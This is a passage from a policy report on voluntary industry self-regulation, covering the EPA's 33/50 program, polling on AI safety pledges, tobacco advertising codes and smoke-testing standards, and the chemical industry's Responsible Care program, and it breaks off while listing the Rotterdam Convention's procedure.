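Innes and Sam estimated that joining had reduced a plant's chance of inspection by 26 percent by 1995, after adjusting for company size, past violations, local air quality and other factors. In a second model, based on the number of visits, the reduction was 37 percent. The chance of an enforcement action was 44 percent lower, although the yearly estimates were uneven and the effect was statistically clear only in 1992 and 1995.

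Companies seem to have expected some relief, since those that had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 were about 12 percentage points more likely to join. This raises a possible objection, because a company that has just had an unusually bad year with inspectors may return to normal without any special treatment. Innes and Sam tested for unmeasured differences between participants and other companies and found no sign that these explained the results.

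Participants may have deserved the lighter treatment. By their estimate, participation cut releases by more than 45 percent of the participants' 1990 level, a much larger reduction than some other studies of the program found. At least 70 percent of that effect came in 1992, before inspections began to fall. Inspectors may have rewarded companies for real progress and used the time they saved on worse polluters. However, the statistical model accounted for each plant's earlier releases, so lower emissions of these chemicals do not fully explain the drop in inspections. Fewer inspections also gave officials fewer chances to learn what was happening inside the plants, a disadvantage if they later have to write or enforce stricter rules.

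Dana and Nadler mention work by Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell suggesting that regulators may instead demand more from a company that has shown it can do better. Companies that expect this have less reason to join a program. The 33/50 evidence points toward leniency, but it comes from a single agency program in the early 1990s.

Innes and Sam also found some support for forestalling as a motive. After adjusting for other differences, they found that companies were more likely to join if they operated in states where the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had more members per head. This finding depends on the adjustments, because in the raw data participants came from states with slightly lower membership. It is also evidence about what companies hoped to achieve, not about whether campaigners or legislators became less interested in a law.

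### Public opinion after three years of AI pledges

By June 2026, AI companies had been making public safety pledges for nearly three years, and most Americans still wanted binding rules. In the AI Policy Institute poll that month, voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 percent. The pledges hadn't removed the demand for law, though that demand might have been higher without them.

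*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries, showing them proposals whose features varied at random, including whether a government or a private body would be in charge. On average, respondents preferred government authority. They clearly preferred it for AI in policing but had no clear preference between the two for AI in the workplace. A voluntary code might therefore satisfy people more easily in some uses of AI than in others.

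The same survey found no significant relationship between trust in technology companies and support for AI regulation. If pledges reduced demand for law mainly by making companies seem trustworthy, people who trust the companies should want less regulation. Political ideology made no difference either, unlike in Dana and Nadler's findings on other corporate practices.

Americans also have a poor opinion of the companies' motives. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026), a poll of 1,690 adults, found that only 9.1 percent thought AI companies designed their own proposals for regulation mainly to protect the public. This suspicion could make a pledge less reassuring than the programs in the Malhotra experiments, where respondents only had to accept that companies were acting.

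These surveys measured what people want from AI rules, not how a pledge changes their minds. To measure a pledge's effect, researchers would have to tell a random half of their respondents about a real one and then ask everyone about a specific bill. It would also help to ask how much of the industry people think the pledge covers. Six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, and the Malhotra results suggest that the accord would weaken demand for law more if the public thinks those six are the whole industry.

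## What did the voluntary agreements on tobacco achieve?

The survey experiments measured reactions to a code within minutes. Tobacco agreements can be studied over a much longer period, because American and British officials bargained with cigarette makers for decades. Lawsuits later put the companies' internal papers in public archives. These papers often show what companies wanted from an agreement, but it is harder to establish whether they got it.

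### From the Frank Statement to an advertising code

In January 1954, as reports spread that tobacco caused cancer in mice, American tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. The advertisement, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* (1954), said the companies believed their products were not harmful to health. It also pledged money for research, which the new committee would distribute. The pledge did not limit how companies sold cigarettes, but it gave the public a reason to wait for more evidence.

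Some company scientists already found the evidence persuasive. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. A British American Tobacco scientist who visited experts in the United States and Canada in 1958 reported that all but one of them believed smoking caused lung cancer. The committee paid for little work on the question. In a 1989 survey of scientists the committee had funded, only one in six said their research concerned smoking and health. Notes from a 1978 meeting show that company officials valued the program mainly for public relations.

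The next agreement was the government's idea. In the late 1950s, smaller cigarette makers were competing to advertise the lowest tar and nicotine. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, thought these figures implied an unproven health benefit, and in February 1960 it persuaded the industry to stop using them. *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970* (Calfee, 1985) calculates that average tar and nicotine, weighted by sales, had fallen by more than a third in the three years before the agreement. The decline then slowed sharply. The agreement seemed likely to help Reynolds and American Tobacco, which had never advertised tar content, while smaller rivals lost the main selling point of their new brands.

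Although a regulator had asked for it, the voluntary agreement in this case kept information from consumers. Calfee, an economist at the FTC, thought competition would have informed smokers better than the agency did. How much the agreement harmed smokers depends on whether lower tar readings meant lower intake, and later research cast doubt on that.

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, and the FTC proposed compulsory warnings on packs and in advertisements. About three months later, nine manufacturers announced the Cigarette Advertising Code. The code, which *Decision and Aftermath* (Pontius, 1966) reprints in full, was stricter than most voluntary codes. An administrator with no financial interest in tobacco had to approve advertisements before they ran and could charge a company up to $100,000 for a violation. Models had to be at least 25 years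 old. Companies could not advertise on television programs "directed primarily" to people under 21, hand out samples on campuses, or use athletes or entertainers to endorse cigarettes.

That last phrase left room for general-audience programs that many teenagers watched. Pontius, who had worked in advertising, compared advertisements from before and after the code and concluded that it had not changed their main thrust. Richards, Tye and Fischer, in *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States* (1996), found that companies had regularly violated its major provisions and quietly dismantled the enforcement system soon after adopting it. A revised code in 1990 left out enforcement.

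The code also continued the ban on most tar claims, which obstructed the FTC after it changed its mind in 1966 and encouraged companies to publish tar figures. Lorillard, whose low-tar Kent brand had suffered under the ban, left the code at once. The code's administrator, former New Jersey governor Robert Meyner, opposed the FTC's new policy and, according to Calfee, persuaded the eight other manufacturers to stay. But American Tobacco soon began advertising tar figures too. Lorillard's departure shows that a firm can easily reverse the kind of commitment that the forestalling model treats as permanent.

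### The 1965 law and the warnings it prevented

The FTC wanted packs to warn that smoking "is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases", according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965*. The historian Sarah Milov told Jordan Friedman in an interview for History.com that the industry preferred regulation by Congress because it expected lawmakers to protect its interests. Companies lobbied hard against the FTC's references to death.

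The U.S. *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* (1965) required cigarette packs to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." It indefinitely barred federal agencies, states and cities from requiring any other health statement on packs. Until July 1969, it also barred them from requiring health warnings in advertisements. One of the law's stated purposes was to protect commerce from "diverse, nonuniform, and confusing" rules.

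Because the FTC's proposal was so specific, it is possible to measure what the law delayed.

| What the FTC proposed in 1964 | What Congress did in 1965 | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| A warning on every pack | Required a milder one | January 1966 |
| A warning in advertisements | Forbade it until July 1969 | 1972, through an FTC consent order |
| Wording that named cancer | Left it out | 1985, under a law passed in 1984 |

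Smokers therefore waited about eight years for warnings in advertisements and more than twenty for warnings that named a disease. By Carpenter and Moss's test, this is a fairly strong case of capture. The law moved away from what the FTC had said the public needed, and *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention* (2024) attributes both the milder wording and the ban on state and local rules to the industry's lobbying. According to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, a *New York Times* editorial at the time called the act "a shocking piece of special-interest legislation".

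How much the voluntary code contributed to the law is less clear. Richards and colleagues report that the industry has used the code ever since to argue against local, state and federal rules. But the industry had powerful allies in Congress, who might have passed the same law without the code.

The ban on state rules probably mattered a lot. *Origins in the USA in the 1980s of the warning* describes what happened with smokeless tobacco, which the 1965 law did not cover. Massachusetts required a warning about addiction and mouth cancer in July 1985, and 26 states had passed laws of their own by the following January. Smokeless tobacco makers then negotiated for a federal warning to replace the state ones. Cigarette makers had secured that protection twenty years earlier, before most states had acted.

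The law also helped the companies in court. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (2009) argues that the warning gave them an important defence against smokers who sued, since they could say that the pack had told smokers of the danger. The same article describes the law as blocking any state or local control of cigarette advertising, but the 1965 text ruled out only required statements about health, and Congress widened it in a later act. Even so, the Supreme Court ruled five to four in 2008 that smokers could use state fraud law to challenge claims that cigarettes were "light", as the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act and Preemption Revisited* explains.

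### Why the industry offered to leave television

In February 1969 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, said it would propose banning broadcast cigarette advertising if Congress let the 1965 restrictions expire. EBSCO, a reference publisher, links this threat to the agreement that followed. In July, Joseph Cullman of Philip Morris told a Senate subcommittee that the industry was willing to end all radio and television advertising by September 1970. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969*, Congress banned these ads from January 1971, four months later than the industry had offered.

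The threat seems to have worked as the forestalling model would predict, except that a law followed anyway. The companies had another reason to stop advertising on air. Since 1967, stations had been broadcasting anti-smoking messages, which largely disappeared when the advertisements did. Calfee cites researchers who believed the ban might have increased smoking for this reason, and one review of evidence that the industry favored the ban. If the industry did favor it, companies gave up broadcast advertising they no longer valued much, and the law applied the same limit to all of them.

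Restrictions on one kind of advertising also leave companies free to buy another. The 1998 settlement between American states and the major tobacco companies was legally binding, but it covered only some marketing. *Reported awareness of tobacco advertising and promotion in China* reports that in 1999 American tobacco companies spent 73 percent more on newspaper advertising than in 1998 and 64 percent more on direct mail. Their total spending rose 22 percent to $8.24 billion.

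West German officials anticipated this problem when cigarette makers drafted a voluntary agreement in 1965–66 to restrict advertising that appealed to young people. The Federal Cartel Office objected that the agreement did not limit total advertising spending. According to *Inhaling Democracy*, a history of cigarette advertising in the country, the office reasoned that an agreement that did not reduce the industry's profits would not reduce smoking, and so could not justify an exception to competition law. This test was stricter than the one most health ministries applied, and it may be too strict, because a code could change who smokes without changing total sales for years.

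### Britain's thirty years of negotiated agreements

Britain banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965 but relied on negotiation to control most other marketing. In 1971, while a private member's bill on warnings was before Parliament, manufacturers agreed to print on packs a government warning that smoking could damage health. Later agreements restricted where and how companies could advertise. The 1986 agreement, for instance, ended cigarette advertising in cinemas and created a monitoring committee. Its members were officials and industry representatives under an independent chairman, so the industry helped judge its own compliance.

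Sport gave the companies another way to reach the public. *Bringing you the best*, a history of cricket sponsorship by the cigarette maker John Player & Sons between 1969 and 1986, describes research that the firm's parent company received in 1956. The researchers recommended recruiting smokers aged roughly 15 to 23 and showing that sportsmen and healthy-looking people often smoked. Sponsoring a cricket league associated the brand with athletes without any of them having to endorse it, and the BBC's coverage of the matches put the brand's name back on television.

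*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025), an article on the lessons of British tobacco control, calls the agreements ineffective and reports that the industry regularly breached them. According to the article, governments took at least 30 years to recognise that the industry's financial interests conflicted with public health. At first they took advice from a committee that included industry-nominated scientists, and a later committee had to consult the companies and depended on their research. This was a poor result by the standards of capacity set out earlier, because officials gained experience of negotiating but still relied on the industry for some of their knowledge.

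European legislation made pack warnings compulsory in Britain in the early 1990s, about two decades after the first voluntary agreement. Parliament then banned most tobacco advertising and sponsorship in the Tobacco Advertising and Promotion Act 2002, which took effect in stages from 2003. Britain therefore moved from voluntary to binding rules, but neither law was planned as a second stage of the 1971 agreement.

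### How a smoking machine measures tar

Industry's most lasting influence has been on the method for measuring tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide in cigarette smoke. Laboratories cannot easily record what each smoker inhales, so they use a machine that draws puffs of a fixed size from cigarettes at fixed intervals. A glass-fibre pad traps the particles in the smoke. Technicians weigh the pad and extract the nicotine from it. Tar is the trapped material minus the nicotine and water. Technicians measure carbon monoxide in the gas that passes through the pad.

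The result depends heavily on how the machine puffs. *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco*, a 2024 study of Australian cigarettes, used two methods. In the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) method, the machine takes a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute. In a more demanding method developed for Canadian regulators, it takes a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds, and the holder covers any ventilation holes in the filter.

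These tiny holes let in air that dilutes the smoke. If half of a puff enters through the holes, a 35-millilitre puff contains only 17.5 millilitres of smoke drawn through the tobacco. A simplified calculation shows how much smoke each method draws in a minute:

| Share of the puff entering through the holes | ISO method | Canadian method, holes covered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 ml | 110 ml | 3.1 |
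| Half | 17.5 ml | 110 ml | 6.3 |
| Four-fifths | 7 ml | 110 ml | 15.7 |

The difference in tar per cigarette is usually smaller than these ratios, because a cigarette burns out sooner when the smoker puffs harder and more often. But the table shows why the ISO method most favours the most heavily ventilated brands. A manufacturer can lower its official reading by adding ventilation holes, without changing the tobacco.

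Unlike the ISO machine, people often cover the holes with their lips or fingers, and they can take larger or more frequent puffs if they find a cigarette weak. Calfee cites tests in which blocking the holes raised yields by 59 to 293 percent. In another study, the cigarettes' official nicotine ratings differed by up to seven times, but smokers' intake differed by only 30 to 40 percent. Low-tar cigarettes may therefore have reduced intake for some people, though by far less than their ratings suggested. The National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 13* (2001) found that advertising had led consumers to see filtered and low-tar cigarettes as safer.

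The companies knew that filter design could distort the test. In 1981 Brown and Williamson launched Barclay, a brand with a new filter and a very low tar rating. Reynolds and Philip Morris complained to the FTC that Barclay's official figures were inaccurate, and the agency obtained an injunction against using them in the brand's advertisements. Liggett and Myers replied that the official figures were inaccurate for most brands. The FTC had treated Barclay as a special case, but the research suggested that many other low-tar brands had a similar problem.

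### How the method became European law

The FTC, not the industry, set the first official standard for machine testing in 1966, and it began publishing its own ratings in 1967. CORESTA, a research organization through which tobacco companies cooperate, published a similar method in 1969. After years of laboratory comparisons, many of them organized by CORESTA, ISO adopted a common standard in 1991.

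Bialous and Yach, in *Whose standard is it, anyway?* (2001), searched company documents released through American litigation and found that the industry, working through CORESTA, had played a major role in supplying the evidence for ISO's tobacco standards and proposing their content. They concluded that the standards were inadequate for regulation and could not support any health claim. The industry exerted its influence more by helping to make the original puff an international norm after its weaknesses were known than by choosing it.

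Companies can ordinarily ignore voluntary standards, but the EU's 2014 tobacco directive made some ISO standards binding. It limits each cigarette to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 of nicotine and 10 of carbon monoxide, as measured by those standards. In 2018 ISO published a more intense method, which uses larger, more frequent puffs and blocks all ventilation, according to *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products*, but the directive still refers to the older one. Even the intense method may understate some people's exposure, since *Characteristic Human Individual Puffing Profiles Can Generate More TNCO* (2020) found that real smokers' puffing patterns could produce higher yields.

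In 2018 a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking asked the national product safety authority to remove filter cigarettes that exceeded the legal limits when smoked. The Dutch public health institute had tested cigarettes with their filter holes covered, and DutchNews (2022) reported tar at up to 26 times "the official norm". That figure probably compares a brand with its own ISO reading rather than with the legal limit, since 26 times the limit would be 260 milligrams of tar from a cigarette that holds less than a gram of tobacco. *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), published on the foundation's website TabakNee, gives an average of two to three times the official values.

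The authority refused, and the dispute reached the EU's highest court. In the first ruling, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the judges held that the ISO method was valid and bound manufacturers. They would not judge the 2014 directive by studies that appeared after legislators had passed it. But the EU had never published the ISO standards in its official journal, so the method did not bind the general public. If the foundation wasn't bound, a national court had to find a method suited to how people actually smoke.

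In November 2022 a Rotterdam court found "strong indications" that filter cigarettes broke the limits and gave the safety authority six weeks to start ensuring compliance. The authority appealed, and the Court of Justice of the European Union answered further questions in April 2026. Its *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) explains that people must have free access, at the EU's expense, to standards that a health law relies on. But because the foundation had been able to read these standards, it could not use a different method to have cigarettes withdrawn. The case then went back to a Dutch appeals tribunal.

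TabakNee suggests that someone who had not seen the standards might do better in court. That advantage would probably end once the EU provides free access to them. France's National Committee Against Smoking says in *Cigarette emissions* (2026) that the ruling also limits national authorities' freedom to use other methods, even when these reveal higher exposure. The European Commission can still change the method, and campaigners hope it will in the coming revision of the directive. TabakNee and the French committee both oppose the industry, but they agree with the court on who can change the method.

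The industry entrenched itself in an unusually durable way because it helped write the test that the law uses. A company whose heavily ventilated cigarettes pass the ISO test is obeying the law, so it is harder to criticise than one that broke a pledge.

### Codes as an alternative to a treaty

Companies used codes in much the same way in countries that were only beginning to regulate. In India, the industry promoted a voluntary advertising code before the health ministry introduced a bill in December 1994. *Tobacco industry thwarts ad ban legislation in India in the 1990s* reports that the industry rejected a version from the country's advertising standards council partly because it banned celebrity testimonials. American manufacturers had accepted such a ban in their own code thirty years earlier.

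A document from Lebanon in 2000 describes the method more openly. It advised companies to agree on which marketing practices they would give up, preferably voluntarily, and to have a list of "reasonable concessions" ready in case legislation was threatened. *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* quotes the hope that this would "put the matter to bed" for many years. The forestalling model describes the same strategy.

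In 2001 British American Tobacco, Philip Morris and Japan Tobacco published international marketing standards while governments were negotiating the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. Under the standards, companies were not to aim advertising at young people or use models who looked younger than 25, a rule much like that in the 1964 American code. *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, a study of company documents from that period, found that the companies wanted to avoid strong legislation by presenting self-regulation as an effective alternative. They also worked together on a global code to prevent youth smoking, which they intended as an alternative to the treaty.

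The voluntary agreements did not prevent a binding treaty. In 2003 the World Health Assembly adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which requires each country to ban all tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship as far as its constitution allows. By then negotiators had access to many of the papers that American litigation had made public, which may have made another voluntary code less persuasive.

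Article 5.3 of the treaty requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's interests. Guidelines adopted in 2008 advise them not to accept or endorse an industry code as a substitute for enforceable law. *There is no place for Tobacco Industry sponsorship in Continuing Professional Development* notes that the guidelines also warn against front groups, and that related guidance tells organizations involved in education and research to refuse the industry's money.

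But Article 5.3 does less to keep industry out of technical work. The Dutch foundation objected in its case that tobacco companies had helped write the ISO method. The EU court ruled in 2022 that Article 5.3 does not forbid all industry participation, and that participation alone did not make the law invalid. A government can therefore refuse an industry's code of conduct and still adopt a test that the industry helped design. The 2025 paper on Britain recommends that governments apply the lessons of tobacco to alcohol, fossil fuels and ultra-processed food, where companies face similar conflicts of interest.

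### Did the agreements do any good?

The best argument for the agreements is that they provided some protection when a law was unlikely or years away. Britain's 1971 agreement put a warning on packs about twenty years before one became compulsory. The American code at least stated that companies should not use athletes to sell cigarettes or give samples to students, and critics could hold them to it. After the FTC proposed a rule in 1970, the major companies agreed to print the agency's tar and nicotine figures in their advertisements, which gave smokers a common measure without a long legal fight.

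The warnings are the strongest of these examples, although the American one came from a law. Evidence that the early wording changed behavior is weak. *The effectiveness of anti-vaping health communication campaigns* describes a 1967 FTC report that found no effect on cigarette consumption, and sales rose in the first two months after the label appeared. We don't know what sales would have been without the label, so it may have had a small effect. By 1981 the FTC considered the warning overexposed, outdated and too abstract, according to *Young Adults' Perceptions of Cigarette Warning Labels*.

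Advertising seems to have affected how strongly people reacted to health news. In 1953 and 1954, while brands were using health fears to win smokers from their rivals, cigarette sales per person fell by 2.8 and then 6.1 percent. After the Surgeon General's much more authoritative report, sales per person fell by 3.5 percent in 1964 and rose by 1.5 percent the next year. Calfee attributes part of this weaker response to the agreements that had removed mentions of health and tar from advertising. The comparison gives his view some support, but much else had changed in ten years, including how much smokers already knew.

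The 1970 tar pledge had a measurable result. Average tar and nicotine in the FTC's tests fell by about a third between 1970 and 1981, though much of the decline came from ventilated filters, so smokers' actual intake fell by less. The FTC had built public capacity, with its own testing program and records of every major brand, and had used the threat of a rule to get the results to smokers. But its test did not reflect how people smoke, and in 1985 it was still using almost the same machine settings as in the late 1960s.

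## Did the chemical industry's own safety program change its conduct?

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program for improving its safety and environmental record, is easier to judge than the tobacco agreements. American plants had to report their toxic releases to the government whether or not their owners had joined, so researchers could compare members with non-members. They found no sign that the program reduced pollution. There is better evidence that it reduced accidents, though it is far from conclusive.

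### From Bhopal to a set of codes

On December 3, 1984, methyl isocyanate gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) puts the death toll at between 3,000 and 10,000, and some estimates are higher. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole industry. Industry polls found that most Americans, except those living near a plant, did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Dave Buzelli, a vice president of Dow Chemical, later recalled realising that a company could have the best record in the world and still suffer from a competitor's accident.

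Responsible Care began in Canada in the mid-1980s. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted its own version in October 1989, and British producers adopted the program that year too. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop counted versions in 45 countries by 2000, and Impakter's *Responsible Care* gives a more recent figure of 67.

The American version had ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, process safety, workers' health, distribution, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers. They specified what companies should manage but not the results they should achieve. King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases"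 without giving an amount. A company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

### How much power did the association have?

The association required its members to adopt Responsible Care. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none for doing so when King and Lenox wrote. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the weak enforcement, because it limits how far competitors may punish one another for breaking a collective agreement. Expulsion was also a fairly weak threat because, as Nash notes, companies can get many of the benefits of an association's lobbying without belonging to it.

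Members had informal ways to press one another. Chief executives of leading companies questioned laggards at regional meetings. Chemical companies also buy much of their material from each other, so a large customer could make demands of a small supplier. Some scholars expected this pressure to be enough. Others expected companies to join for the good publicity and do little, especially if membership helped them argue after an accident that they had followed accepted practice.

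### The register that made a test possible

The data used to examine this disagreement came from the Toxic Release Inventory, the public register of emissions that Congress created in 1986, two years after Bhopal. The members' reports to the association could not settle the disagreement because they described each company's progress in adopting the practices, and non-members did not file them.

A plant with at least ten full-time employees had to report its releases if, in a year, it made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. King and Lenox estimate that the register covered more than 95 percent of the chemical industry's production volume. It included non-members and went back to 1987, almost three years before the program began, so researchers had a comparison group and earlier data. King and Lenox thought a study like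 theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

The register had weaknesses too. Plants reported their own releases. They did not report how much they produced, so a fall in emissions might only mean that a plant was making less. A pound of one chemical can also be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted releases by toxicity, using the thresholds above which companies must report an accidental spill. The threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for relatively harmless ones such as isopropyl alcohol, so they counted a pound of the most toxic chemicals as equal to 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

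### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. Companies that joined the program were larger and better known than others, and had higher emissions than similar companies.

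The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990 the average non-member's yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for the average member. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn critics' attention to the companies that stayed out.

They were cautious about concluding that membership itself slowed progress. When they controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant. That test had little data, because it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would make them look dirtier.

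Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to improve on this work. They found that a figure King and Lenox had used to estimate plant size was unreliable, since a plant whose output had fallen by 20 percent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. They also dealt more directly with the problem that companies choose whether to join, by looking for influences on a company's decision that should not affect emissions at the plant they were studying. Suppose Dow is under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs the company less, because it has to do some of the work anyway, but the pressure should not directly change emissions at its plant in Louisiana. Membership due to such pressure is therefore a fairer test of the program. The method would fail if cleaner technology spread from the New Jersey plant to the Louisiana one.

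Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee at 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their main estimates of the program's effect ranged from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase, so they could rule out a large benefit but not a harmful effect. A later analysis of 3,278 plants found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither study found that the program made members cleaner on average.

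### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two economists reached a more favourable result in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They matched the register to federal records of workplace accidents that killed at least one person or hospitalised at least three. Their data covered 2,963 plants and 304 such accidents from 1988 to 2001.

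Members' plants had more accidents than others, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. But members also tended to run larger and more hazardous plants. To estimate what would have happened without the program, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used a regulation that required plants to control certain hazardous air pollutants. A company that already had to cut these emissions could join Responsible Care at little extra cost, and the equipment for cutting them does little to prevent explosions or falls. The table gives the estimates for members' plants from their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

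| Accidents per 100 member plants a year | Without the program | With the program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Accidents related to process safety or the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 |

The first row implies that the program prevented 69 percent of serious accidents. This result and the one in the second row are statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a lenient standard, and the result for fatal accidents is not significant. The first two rows are also inconsistent, because the accidents in the second are a subset of those in the first and cannot outnumber them. Serious accidents are so rare that the model seems unable to estimate their number precisely.

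Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also compared members' plants with non-members' plants that had similar recorded characteristics. They estimated that members had 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year than they would otherwise have had, a reduction of roughly 30 percent. This method cannot adjust for unrecorded differences, but its result is easier to believe. Even this smaller reduction would save about $180 million a year.

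### Why accidents might fall when pollution did not

Chemical companies had good reason to care about safety at one another's plants, because an accident at one company could lower its competitors' share prices. Barnett and King followed share prices for five days after each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the share prices of other companies in the same branch of the industry by about 0.3 percent. The average loss was about 1.1 percent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible after the program began.

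Routine emissions are less likely to have this effect. They rarely make national news, and the public register lists them by plant, so critics can blame a particular polluter instead of the whole industry.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran emphasise the difference in cost between preventing accidents and cutting pollution. A company can prevent some accidents by getting senior managers to pay attention to safety, which Responsible Care encouraged through its self-audits and the reports that chief executives had to sign. Workers have their own reasons to cooperate, and fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs. Cutting pollution, by contrast, often requires new equipment or a redesigned process, and it may bring the company no financial return, particularly since the law did not limit some of the chemicals on the register.

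The share prices don't show that plants became safer, though, because Barnett and King measured how much each accident hurt other companies, not how often accidents happened. They think this harm fell because members had opened their plants to visitors, explained the risks to local officials and coordinated their response to emergencies. One city manager who toured an Exxon plant said it had eased his fears, although he still expected accidents. Non-members benefited as well as members, and the industry could have gained this benefit without improving its performance. Such reassurance can also forestall a law. If the accident study is right, some of the reassurance was justified, but the pollution studies give the public no similar reason for confidence.

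### Did outside auditors help?

King and Lenox concluded that programs like this one probably need informed outsiders to check members and penalise those that do too little. In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. According to Quality Digest, a trade magazine, the association acted partly because outside groups gave the program little support and most of its requirements had since become law.

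Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. Auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) explains that the auditors examine how a company manages its environmental and safety work. But the standard does not set an emissions level that plants must meet.

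Their draft compared members' plants with others before and after 2005. Members' average releases fell from about 190,000 pounds a year to 120,000, while other plants' fell from 98,000 to 80,000. But a few very large plants can dominate an average in pounds, and when the researchers looked at proportional changes, releases had fallen by about half in both groups. Members showed some signs of pulling ahead in 2009 and 2010, which could mean that certification takes years to work.

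In the published version, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and also found that certification had no statistically discernible overall effect on emissions. An audit can establish that a company is following the code, but it may not change much if the code lets the company choose its own targets.

### The industry's reply

When the King and Lenox findings attracted attention in 2002, the industry replied that the program they had studied no longer existed. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reported that the industry had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security program with outside verification. The industry also pointed out that the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg had recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative. The first part of this reply was reasonable, since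 the data ended in 1996, but the later research on certification weakens it. King believes the criticism helped bring about the reforms, and in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* he cites a federal government report that credited his and Lenox's work with a direct role.

The American Chemistry Council now publishes results for its members and says that nearly 1,200 of their plants undergo outside audits. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reported that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants had risen 2 percent since 2017, and noted that the number of plants reporting them had grown by 14 percent. The 2025 edition reported a 6 percent fall since 2017. It also reported emissions intensity for sulphur and nitrogen oxides, where the 2024 edition had listed reductions in emissions. Intensity is usually the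 amount released per unit of output, and it can fall while total pollution rises. Both editions cover only members, so they don't show whether members have done better than the rest of the industry.

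## How did voluntary chemical programs affect later law?

Bhopal led to Responsible Care and, according to Peter Hough, also inspired a code of conduct on pesticides from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Part of that code later became binding through the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals that Hough has written about. This is the clearest case of a voluntary chemical program that prepared governments for a binding rule. Three EPA programs had more mixed results.

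### How prior informed consent became binding

In the 1980s a company could export a pesticide that its own government had banned, and many importing countries had no way to judge the danger. FAO launched its pesticide code in 1985. Two years later the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published the London Guidelines, which helped countries manage industrial chemicals. In 1989, according to FAO, the two organizations added prior informed consent to both texts to deal with exports of banned pesticides. Under this procedure, an importing country learns about the hazard and decides whether to accept the chemical in future.

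Countries took part voluntarily, but at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, officials called for a binding version by 2000. According to the Rotterdam Convention's official history, talks began in March 1996 and ended two years later, well ahead of that deadline. Governments adopted the treaty in September 1998 and applied its procedure voluntarily until it entered into force in February 2004.

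The procedure has five steps:

1. Each country names a national authority to send and receive information.
2. When a country bans or severely restricts a chemical, its authority has 90 days to notify the treaty's secretariat.
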